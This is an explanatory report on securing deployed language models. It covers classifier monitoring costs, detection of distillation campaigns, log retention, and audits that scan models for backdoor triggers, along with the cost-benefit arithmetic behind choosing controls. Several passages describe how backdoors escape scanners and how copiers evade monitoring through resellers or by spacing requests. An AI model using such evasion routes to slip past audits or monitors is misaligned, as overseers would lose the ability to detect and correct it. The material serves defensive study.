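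In tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first system added 23.7% to the computation needed for inference. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the checks cheaper in three steps:

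1. They replaced separate checks of the question and the answer with one classifier that reads the answer in the context of the question while the model is writing it. This was harder to fool, but needed about 50% more computation than the earlier system.
2. They put a smaller classifier in front, about a third of the size. It examines everything and passes roughly a tenth of the exchanges to the larger one. If a small check takes one unit of computation and a large one three, 100 exchanges take 100 + 30 = 130 units instead of 300. Together with other improvements, this cut the computation by a factor of 5.4.
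3. They added a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already calculated while writing its answer. Because it reuses that work, it needs almost no computation of its own.

The final system needed less than a fortieth of the computation used by the first step's classifier. Based on the 50% and the original 23.7%, that is 0.9% of the main model's computation, though this figure is approximate because the old and new systems guarded different models. The researchers also ran the new system in the background on real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic.

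Extra computation can delay responses. The headline results don't include waiting times, but the earlier queue example illustrates the effect. In that example, a server handling eight requests per second at 0.10 seconds each took 0.50 seconds to respond on average. The last row of the table assumes that the classifier runs on the same server and lengthens each request's processing time by its share of the computation.

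| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Added computation | 23.7% | roughly 0.9% |
| Refusals or flags per million | 3,800 | 500 |
| Average response time in the example | 11.9 seconds | 0.52 seconds |

A provider would add servers long before its customers had to wait 12 seconds, so the older system would mostly cost the provider money. The classifier can also run on separate hardware while the main model writes, which removes much of the delay.

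The newer system also gives better protection. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a single method that got answers to all eight forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Reducing the overhead of monitoring therefore didn't require weakening it, and a provider that kept the 2025 design would be accepting an avoidable loss.

The 0.05% figure may not apply to detecting copying, because a copier's request for a well-explained loan decision is identical to a bank's, whereas a request for help with a nerve agent is suspicious in itself. Anthropic says it has built separate classifiers for attempts to extract its models' abilities and strengthened them in 2026, but neither of its reports on copying gives the classifiers' error rates.

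### Keeping logs

A provider can recognise a repeated prompt only if it has kept some record of the earlier ones, and that record may have to go back several weeks. In OpenAI's case, the first requests came on 1 July and the big increase on 24 July. A provider that deleted its logs after a week would have lost the beginning of the campaign before the increase prompted anyone to look for it.

The banks in the example may want no logs, because their questions contain borrowers' confidential accounts and anyone who breaks into the log can read them. Many business customers therefore ask for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their requests or the answers.

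Zero retention can also conceal misuse. In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude, partly through a zero-retention service that hid the content. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and the researchers kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention. Anthropic concluded that providers need to keep some data to offer such abilities in biology safely. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but its investigation supports it.

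Monitoring for copying can also expose people who aren't the provider's customers. According to the same report, Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their own users' requests to Claude. Its investigators could describe camera footage of one tracked individual, valid passwords for a Russian government database and a technology company's internal plans. These users thought they were using a Chinese model and had never agreed to give Anthropic anything.

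A company has several options between storing everything and storing nothing:

| What the company keeps | What it can still detect | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full text for 30 days | Repeated prompts, shared topics, most stolen keys | Customers' privacy for a month |
| Times, volumes, payments and addresses only | Linked accounts, sudden changes in use | Any view of what the customer asked |
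| A classifier's score for each exchange | Accounts with many suspicious scores | The evidence behind a score |
| Hashes of the prompts | Exact repeats | Repeats with one word changed |

The last three options protect the text but make it harder to correct mistakes. A reviewer who sees only that a bank sent 20,000 requests with high scores can't tell whether it was assessing loans or copying the model. The company could ask the bank for permission to look at a sample, which an honest bank might grant and a copier would probably refuse. It could also keep the full text only for new customers and shorten how long it keeps the text once it knows them.

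Deleting the logged text after 30 days doesn't help if too many employees can read it in the meantime. The two-person approval that protects the weights would also work for the logs, because reviewers should need the full text only for flagged accounts.

### Copying that monitoring misses

Banning accounts slows a determined copier but does not stop it for long. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several laboratories rent access from the same resellers.

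Resellers also make the pattern less clear. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests, which makes an account look less like a copier's. Some resellers use stolen API keys, so blocking a key also cuts off the company that owns it. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own resale service through a shell company with no visible connection to it. The service offered only American models, and Anthropic inferred that its purpose was to collect customers' conversations.

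Copying is hardest to detect when the copier buys conversations from third parties. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought users' conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged them. These users were using Claude for their own purposes, so their traffic showed no pattern of copying. The credit-analysis company could face the same problem if a bank reached its model through a software supplier that kept the answers and sold them. Forbidding this in its contracts and checking which suppliers the banks use would work better than looking for it in the traffic.

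Monitoring also works best against very large campaigns, but an attacker may not need one to make a useful copy. Anthropic found that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The trace-inversion attack by Zhang and colleagues used only 10,000 questions. A competitor with one account at the credit-analysis company could ask that many in half a night, and its traffic would look no heavier than that of a bank reassessing its borrowers.

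Nobody knows how many such cases providers miss, because the published campaigns are only those that someone noticed. The 90% catch rate in the illustrative example would therefore be the hardest figure for a real provider to measure. The provider can estimate it by paying testers to copy its model without telling the monitoring staff. One tester might send 500 questions a night, another 5,000, and a third might spread questions over ten accounts. The provider can then record how many answers each tester collects before the staff contact them.

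## Auditing training data, models and access records

Monitoring follows live use, so it can miss a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet or a record that someone altered months ago. A periodic audit can find such problems. An auditor who didn't do the original work compares a fixed version of the system, and the records from a fixed period, with a written standard. The auditor keeps the evidence so that another person can repeat the check.

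An audit does not change the model's answers, but it takes staff time, delays releases and creates a security risk by giving outsiders access to the data and weights.

### From the data to the model file

The credit-analysis company's auditor must first check whether the model on the servers came from the data and software the company approved. The company can make this possible by signing a record of every training run, with hashes of the dataset, the training program, the starting model and the finished weights. Each run's finished weights are the next run's starting model, so the records form a chain. If a contractor's data later turns out to be poisoned, the auditor can follow the chain forwards to every version that learned from it.

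A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the vocabulary and the settings. The company can sign them as it signs a dataset, by signing a list of their hashes. Each server checks the signature and the hashes before it loads anything, because loading a model file can run malicious code that attackers have hidden in it, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a 16-gigabyte model takes 16 seconds.

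A valid signature doesn't show that the model was free of poison when the company signed it.

The training record could also be false. To test it, the auditor can repeat parts of the training from saved checkpoints. Suppose a run is divided into 100 stretches and the auditor repeats five at random. If someone secretly added data in one stretch, the auditor has a 5% chance of repeating it. If ten stretches were altered, the chance of repeating at least one is 42%. The auditor has to tolerate small differences in the weights, since the same training on other hardware gives slightly different results. This test would not detect poisoned data that the company listed honestly.

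### Access logs that reveal changes

An intruder who copies the weights will want to delete the log entry. The company can make deletion visible by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

If each log entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash, changing entry 500 changes every later hash. An intruder who controls the log could recalculate them all, so the company should send the latest hash every hour to a machine that its own administrators can't alter. The intruder can then falsify, without detection, only the entries made since the company last sent a hash.

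A Merkle tree is a variant in which software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, until one remains. The company has to show only about 20 hashes to prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries. An auditor can therefore check one bank's entry without seeing any other bank's.

The company can keep these logs and still delete customers' questions after 30 days, as promised. It logs a hash of each question combined with a secret random number, then deletes the question and the number on time. The chain stays intact, and the auditor can confirm that the bank made a request but not what it asked.

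A thief who uses an engineer's login leaves log entries that look normal. To find these entries, the auditor has to compare the log with other evidence, such as approvals by a second person and the staff holiday calendar.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

An auditor can't find a trigger by trying every phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 125 trillion possible phrases of three tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search:

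1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. Poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned training examples this way, trigger included.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and calculates

   score = γ × attention + δ × randomness + ζ × normality

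Attention measures how much the model draws on a candidate trigger when it processes the question. Randomness measures how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is, and normality measures how likely its usual answer remains. A trigger tends to lower all three, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It then compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if one makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For models that write code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure programs.

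The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from it set off the backdoor about half the time.

| Models tested | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that produces a fixed sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that produces insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

In three of the five fixed-sentence failures, the scanner picked out part of the planted sentence instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

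The scan requires 510 generated texts, a short calculation for each candidate and a few hundred short answers, but no training. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no running times for their scanner, but they report that a rival called BAIT, whose running time grows with the vocabulary, had not finished after 24 hours on the smallest models.

The tests were easier for the scanner than a real audit would be. All 41 fixed-sentence models had the same trigger, and half of the examples in their poisoned training sets contained it. A fraudulent borrower would plant a few dozen examples among thousands, and the model might not memorise those so well. The researchers also set γ and δ differently for the two kinds of backdoor. An auditor wouldn't know which kind to look for and would have to run the scan with both settings. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one came close to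 the threshold, and this result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

The fourth step also needs a measure of harm. The credit-analysis company would have to define its own, such as the share of failing businesses that the model rates as safe.

### Inspecting internal activity

An auditor can also use probes like the one in Anthropic's newer classifiers. If *h* is the list of numbers that one layer of the model produces and *u* holds one weight for each number, the probe's score is

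*u*₁*h*₁ + *u*₂*h*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*h*ₙ

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which such probes recognised when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, although the examples used to fit them contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts their score above 99% on a scale where 50% is guesswork, but distinguishes recognising imminent misbehaviour from finding the trigger. The probes have nothing to detect if no test question contains the trigger, so they are more useful for monitoring than for an audit.

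*LLM Forensics* (2026) used the model's internal features to separate prompts containing a backdoor trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. Features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the model's response, so an auditor who finds such a feature can't assume that switching it off will remove the backdoor.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The auditor trains a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a wider set of prompts and reads the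 ones on which they differ most. One test model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive praise of Harry Potter. On one measure, prompts that triggered it scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while prompts that came close to triggering it scored 3.7.

This takes about as much computing as a short fine-tuning run. It produces a ranked list that a person has to interpret, and it helps only if some prompt comes close to the trigger. The researchers added a few such prompts by hand because they assumed any large collection would contain them. That is plausible for a popular subject like Harry Potter, but less so for an odd phrase in the footnotes of a balance sheet.

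Other scanners examine the model's weights. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) caught every backdoor in its tests, but it also flagged two of six clean models because their developers had used a lower learning rate. Rescaling the measurements removed both false alarms. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) classed clean models as "suspicious" because it found anomalies that it could neither confirm as backdoors nor rule out, so someone has to investigate each anomaly.

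### How much a clean scan should reassure

Let *p* be the probability of a backdoor before the scan and *r* the share of backdoors that the scanner finds. If it never flags a clean model, the probability that remains after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

With *p* at 10% and *r* at 88%, a clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor to 1.3%. But that value of *r* comes from one kind of backdoor. If half of the backdoors the company might face are of kinds the scanner can't find, *r* is 44% and the probability after a clean scan is 5.9%.

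Several kinds of backdoor could escape the Microsoft scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention triggers that vary with context, and attackers who train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. The scanner relies on models memorising their poisoned examples, but Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of this in one of their own models. Phantom Transfer's standard attack has no trigger to find. Direct questions exposed it, but with many false alarms. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a different detector failed on backdoors planted in the layer that turns tokens into numbers, because they did not work as its designers had assumed.

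The largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion weights, so the results may not hold for larger models. A scan of the weights also doesn't cover false entries in a document store or an assistant's memory. The audit report should therefore name the scanner, the kinds of backdoor it can find and the hash of the file it examined, rather than state that the model has no backdoor.

### Staff time and frozen versions

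Reading access records by hand quickly becomes impractical. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) considers a company with 10,000 AI agent sessions a day, 100 of them compromised, and estimates that its detector would flag about 703 harmless ones. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would take 117 hours. The number of false alarms could be nearer 1,200, based on the study's figures for accuracy and recall.

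Random sampling works poorly when misuse is rare. If one access record in 1,000 is improper, an auditor has to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding an improper one. Auditors should instead read every record of the few kinds of access that matter most, such as opening the model weights. If twelve engineers each open the weights once a month, there are 36 records to read each quarter, which takes six hours.

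Reviewing the model takes longer, and the company has to freeze a version while the auditor examines it. Suppose the company releases a new version every month, trained on data up to the day of release. The model's newest training data is then 15 days old on average while that version is in use. A two-week audit before each release raises the average to 29 days. If each audit takes two people ten working days, twelve audits take 240 person-days a year.

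Models also need auditing again after each update, since a few dozen poisoned examples in the latest round of fine-tuning can add a backdoor to a model that passed an audit last month. The backdoor detectors need updating too, and *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* recommends retraining them every quarter and after any major change of model.

The company can reduce the delay by running only the signature checks, an automatic scan and its fixed tests on every release, which takes hours, and doing the full audit once a quarter. That cuts the work to 80 days a year, but poisoning that only a person would notice could stay in the model for up to three months.

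### The auditor as a route for theft

An auditor who receives the weights, the borrowers' records and the logs holds everything that a thief wants, and a firm that audits several developers would be an even better target. But refusing access would mean losing outside scrutiny, which finds faults that insiders miss. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace this view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. His principle supports showing auditors the design of every control, but it doesn't require handing over the weights, which are more like the secret key.

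The choice of access determines what the auditor can find:

| Access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor may miss | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the files | Anything their own tools can detect | Differences between the copies and the live system | A break-in at the auditor's office exposes everything |
| Company machines, on site | Nearly the same, with approved tools | Problems that need unusual tools or more time | Notes, photographs and memory |
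| Restricted interface that runs the auditor's programs and limits the output | Backdoors, missing records, odd log entries | Patterns visible only in raw data | Slow leaks through permitted outputs |
| Agreed program in a TEE | Answers to questions fixed in advance, about a file with a known hash | Anything nobody thought to ask | Attacks on the hardware |
| Customer's API | Bad behaviour that the test questions provoke | Most hidden triggers; origin of the data | Copying through queries |

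The Microsoft scanner needs the model files, so it can't run through an API. It could run behind a restricted interface, because it outputs a list of ten strings with their scores, which is a few kilobytes.

The method of Haselhorst and colleagues is harder to confine. For a model like Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers of 3,584 numbers each, the internal activity for 10,000 prompts takes up about two gigabytes, twice the monthly quota that RAND proposed for researchers. The method also trains a second model to imitate the first, which is close to distillation, but with better data than any customer gets. The auditor should do this work on the company's machines and leave the second model there.

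If an auditor reviews evidence on site and can't take copies away, the audit is harder to repeat later. The company can seal the evidence in its own archive and give the auditor a signed list of hashes. A second auditor can then use the hashes to check that the archived files haven't been replaced. The auditor should also compare the hash of the model under review with that of the model on the live servers, because the company could otherwise present a cleaner version.

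### Legal and voluntary duties

Article 15 of the EU AI Act combines security and performance in one requirement. A high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout its life. Providers must address data poisoning, among other attacks, where appropriate. The article does not specify how to balance accuracy against security, so the provider has to justify its own balance.

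This requirement doesn't apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the Council of the European Union adopted on 29 June 2026, postponed it, and the change is in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that judge the creditworthiness of natural persons. A model that assesses only limited companies is probably outside that category, but one that also rates sole traders might not be. Providers of high-risk credit systems can generally assess their own compliance. They must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification unless they planned and documented the change in advance, so a company that often retrains its model has a reason to describe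 its updates early.

Under a law signed in July 2026, Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance and internal controls. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

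The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill, entitles auditors to all materials they reasonably need but, to reduce the risk of theft, lets developers insist on on-site review and forbid copying or note-taking. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the credit-analysis company would be exempt. Auditors would check whether a developer has followed the law and its own published safety framework. That framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, but a developer could pass the audit without anyone scanning its models for backdoors.

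The nearest deadline, 31 December 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by then to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. This implements an accord they signed at the White House in September. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that President Trump called the accord's standards "morally binding". The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have those standards to audit against.

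## Choosing a set of controls for one system

A hospital group that wants to protect a language model could buy dozens of security controls, and each would take money, speed or staff time. The group can keep the choice manageable by making its decisions in this order:

1. Rank what an attacker could steal or damage, and who might plausibly try.
2. Correct settings that lose security or performance for no benefit, such as old accounts that still work.
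3. Set limits on lost accuracy, delay and wrongly blocked requests before looking at any product.
4. Add controls one at a time, starting with the one that removes most risk per pound.
5. Test the chosen controls together.
6. Set a date for the next review, and list events that would bring it forward, such as a new supplier of training data.

### When a control is worth its price

A control is worth having when

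(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the yearly probabilities of a successful attack without and with the control, *L* is the damage and *C* is the control's yearly cost. If the damage would be £20 million and the control costs £100,000 a year, it has to lower the probability by more than half a percentage point. *C* should include staff time, extra machines and the harm from worse answers as well as the vendor's bill.

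Every control changes *p*₀ for the next one, so the group should repeat the calculation each time it adds a control. For example, monitoring for stolen accounts prevents less harm once staff have hardware login keys.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

This rule tests one control at a known price. In 2002 the accounting researchers Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much to spend in total, which *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains for managers. Let *v* be the probability of a breach under present protection, *L* the loss, *z* the extra spending and *S*(*z*, *v*) the probability that remains after it. The owner chooses *z* to maximise

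(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *L* − *z*

The model assumes that the owner knows all these quantities, decides once, and cares only about the average outcome. It also assumes that each extra pound lowers the probability by less than the pound before, and that no amount of spending brings it to zero. The owner should therefore stop when the next pound would prevent one pound of expected loss.

One of the curves that Gordon and Loeb used is *S* = *v* / (*az* + 1)^*b*, where *a* and *b* describe how well the spending works. If *b* is 1, the best amount is

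*z* = (√(*avL*) − 1) / *a*

Suppose the credit-analysis company faces a 10% yearly chance that someone steals its archive, which would cost it £20 million, and that the first £100,000 spent on security would halve that chance. Then *a* is 1/100,000, and the company should spend about £347,000. That lowers the chance of theft to 2.2% and the expected yearly loss from £2 million to £447,000.

For the two families of curve that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The maximum is 25% when *b* = 1 and rises towards 37% as *b* grows. A more vulnerable system can warrant less spending. In the example in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the best amount for a $100 million database with a 60% chance of a breach is $4 million. By the same arithmetic, it is only $3 million for one with an 80% chance, because the example assumes that spending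 reduces the risk faster for that database.

### Unknown probabilities and catastrophic losses

*Investing in Cybersecurity* acknowledges that owners can only estimate the losses and probabilities roughly. Even ten years without a breach are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a yearly probability as high as 26%. Most companies have no record at all of backdoor attacks on fine-tuned models. If the credit-analysis company knew only that its probability lay between 1% and 30%, the formula's recommended spending could be anywhere from £41,000 to £675,000.

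The company can also use the rule to calculate how much a control must lower the probability of an attack to justify its price. People who can't say whether an attack has a 2% or a 6% chance may still agree that a control lowers that chance by more than half a percentage point.

The assumed curve can also be wrong. A poison filter often has the opposite curve, with most of its protection coming from the last few percentage points of its catch rate. The 37% ceiling may not hold for such a control.

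The Gordon-Loeb model also doesn't account for an attacker who reacts to the defender. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains, and finds that the Gordon-Loeb model often recommends spending too little. With such an attacker, the defender's optimal spending can jump from nothing to a very large amount, and can be as high as the whole potential loss.

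Attacks also come in bursts, and defences become less effective over time. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) assume that each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. Under the settings of one of their simulations, each attack directly triggers 0.6 more on average, which eventually makes the total 2.5 times what it would be without this effect. They found that adjusting spending as attacks happen works better than a fixed budget. This is a good reason to bring a review forward after an attack on a similar organisation.

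Catastrophic losses are a harder problem, because the rule treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £1 billion like a certain loss of £1 million. A company worth £50 million could survive losses of £1 million for a while, but not a loss of £1 billion. It also can't lose more than it owns, so it would count only £50 million of the damage in its own calculation, and others would bear the remaining £950 million.

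Smaller losses also distort the choice when they fall on outsiders. If £15 million of the £20 million loss from the stolen archive fell on borrowers, a company that counted only its own £5 million would spend £124,000 instead of £347,000. For harm that nobody could repair or compensate for, the owner should first set a maximum acceptable probability, then choose the cheapest controls that meet it.

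### A hospital group

Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes an open model on 80,000 old referral letters and runs it on rented GPUs for its 40 clinics. The model drafts new letters and suggests how urgent each case is. It handles 30,000 requests a day and needs 20 machines at the busiest hour, each costing £30,000 a year. All figures for the group are illustrative.

The group's first priority is protecting patients' records, because a leak would be permanent, and its second is keeping urgency ratings correct. Anyone can download the original model, so the weights matter mainly because they may reveal something about the letters. The most likely attacker is a criminal with a stolen staff login, followed by an outside supplier who tampers with letters and by an intruder at the cloud provider. Only staff can query the model, so a rival has little chance to copy it.

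The group decides that its controls may lower accuracy by at most one point overall and two points at any clinic. New medical guidance must reach the model within seven days, and monitoring may wrongly block no more than 20 requests a day.

Suppose it then installs encrypted hardware and monitoring with their default settings. Encryption leaves 85% of the original capacity, and monitoring leaves 90% of that:

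0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765

The group keeps 76.5% of its capacity, so it needs 1 / 0.765, or about 1.31, times as many machines, which means 27 instead of 20. The losses multiply because the monitor takes its share of the capacity left after encryption. If the monitor ran on separate machines, the group would have to count those instead.

The other controls reduce accuracy or take time. A filter discards 5% of the letters, or 4,000. Average accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, but the filter removes 150 of the rare-disease clinic's 600 letters, and accuracy there falls by five points. A 14-day wait for all new letters exceeds the seven-day limit. Monitoring wrongly blocks 0.2% of requests, or 60 a day, and staff spend five hours a day sorting these out.

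The group can correct most of this without removing any of the controls. Someone reads the clinic's 150 flagged letters in five hours and restores the genuine ones. The 14-day wait now applies only to outside suppliers, and the group adds guidance from its own doctors after two days if a colleague has approved it. A second check reduces the false alarms to 15 a day.

Engineers also tune the encrypted setup until the system keeps 98% of its capacity, which is within the range Asad and Grunseid measured with tuned software on newer GPUs.

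| Illustrative figures | Default settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity left by encryption | 85% | 98% |
| Capacity left by monitoring | 90% | 90% |
| Capacity left by both | 76.5% | 88.2% |
| Machines needed | 27 | 23 |
| Loss of accuracy at the worst-affected clinic | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| Longest wait for new guidance | 14 days | 2 days |
| Requests wrongly blocked per day | 60 | 15 |

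Tuning also changes which controls are worth buying. Each probability in the next table assumes that the group already has the controls in the rows above it. Staff time for false alarms costs £40 an hour, and maintaining the tuned encryption costs £25,000 a year.

| Control | Yearly probability of the attack | Damage | Yearly benefit | Cost, default settings | Cost after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
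| Hardware login keys | 8% → 3% | £10m | £500,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Records of each letter's origin | 2% → 1% | £6m | £60,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Filter on training letters | 1% → 0.6% | £6m | £24,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| Monitoring of accounts | 3% → 1.5% | £10m | £150,000 | £163,000 | £108,000 |
| Encrypted hardware | 1% → 0.2% | £10m | £80,000 | £120,000 | £25,000 |
| Vaguer answers to prevent copying | 0.02% → 0.01% | £1m | £100 | £30,000 | £30,000 |

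With default settings, monitoring and encryption each cost more than they save, but both are worthwhile after tuning. Encryption then needs no extra machine, because the 23 machines the group already needs for monitoring have just enough spare capacity. If tuning reached only 90% instead of 98%, the group would need 25 machines, and encryption would cost £85,000 to save £80,000. The filter saves more than it costs even with default settings, but it breaks the limit on accuracy at one clinic, so the group needs to check each control against its limits as well as compare costs with savings.

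The group should measure the capacity of the finished system rather than rely on the multiplication. It should also restart the machines before each run. An early test by Asad and Grunseid showed a 16% loss for a workload that actually lost 2%, because earlier work had left the GPU in a faulty state.

### Controls that undo each other

Two controls that each work well alone can fail when combined. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained over 1,000 small image models to study such conflicts. One control was a watermark, a set of unusual images with chosen labels that the owner trains the model on to recognise a stolen copy later. The other was differential privacy, which limits what a model can memorise. The two conflict because the watermark works only if the model memorises those images.

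Combining the two controls made the watermark much weaker on all three datasets, but accuracy stayed close to what it was with only one control. A company that tested only accuracy would have missed the failure. Adjusting the settings didn't produce a good compromise.

A common rule of thumb is that two controls are compatible if they act at different stages, such as before and during training. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) tested this rule on 30 new combinations, and it scored 36% on a scale where guessing would score 50%. The paper's own method scored 86%. It checks whether the later control blocks an effect that the earlier one relies on, or overwrites the earlier one's changes. For classifiers, this is a quick way to rule out bad pairs of controls, but a company should still test the complete system by attacking it before relying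 on it.

Encryption conflicts with monitoring whenever it hides from the provider the text a monitor has to read. The hospital group can avoid this by running the monitor inside the same TEE as the model, but then it has to update and attest the monitor as well. OpenAI is developing a service of this kind, Private Inference, which hides customers' requests from OpenAI even during processing. It entered closed testing in November, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private-computing team, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties.

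Short log retention makes slow attacks harder to detect. If someone spreads 10,000 questions over 200 days, a seven-day log holds only 350 of them and a 30-day log holds 1,500.

A company that hides its model's weights from thieves also has reason to hide them from outside auditors. *Tyche* (2025) describes a way for a customer, a model's owner and a cloud provider to work together without trusting one another. The model runs in an isolated area inside the customer's protected virtual machine. The customer can't read the weights, and the model's software can send the customer's questions out only through that machine. The owner can check the isolation before supplying the weights. An auditor could take the customer's place and test a model without receiving a copy, although this wouldn't reveal where the training data came from.

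### Logs that stay with the customer

Anthropic has tried to ease the conflict over logs. From June 2026 it kept business customers' conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this with the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one works. Only a few approved reviewers could read flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

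Many regulated companies still couldn't accept the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that these companies would have had to notify their own clients and change contracts before giving another firm sensitive data. Anthropic therefore designed a system in which the customer keeps the logs, and released a test version in November:

1. The customer stores 30 days of requests and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
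2. Anthropic's software, which the cloud service runs, occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes, according to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.
3. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it alerts the customer, whose own staff investigate. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the conversations.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the alert file contains no requests or answers. The system doesn't change the model's answers, price or usage limits, so the customer loses no accuracy. However, the customer has to pay for storage and find staff to handle the alerts.

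Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic hasn't said how long a period its software examines. An attacker could still hide by spacing requests further apart than that period. The system is also better at detecting misuse of a bank's stolen key than at catching a customer who is secretly copying the model, because that customer would be investigating itself.

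OpenAI faces the same difficulty with its own version, Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company sees only an alert's category and severity, and can use them to decide whether to act against an account. A customer who thinks the decision is wrong can choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations, so an honest customer may have to give up some privacy to get a mistake corrected.

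### The same decisions at a laboratory and for an open model

A frontier laboratory would rank its model weights near the top of the assets it needs to protect, and it has to expect attacks by states. If a theft would do $20 billion of damage, a control that costs $50 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of theft by 0.25 percentage points. The laboratory can therefore justify isolated networks and strict limits on outgoing data, which the hospital group could not. Much of the damage might fall on other people, so the laboratory's own losses are a poor guide to how much it should spend.

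Once an open-weight developer has published its model's weights for anyone to download, encrypting them or restricting the model's answers to prevent copying achieves nothing. Keeping the weights secret before release has only temporary value, for example while the developer finishes its safety tests.

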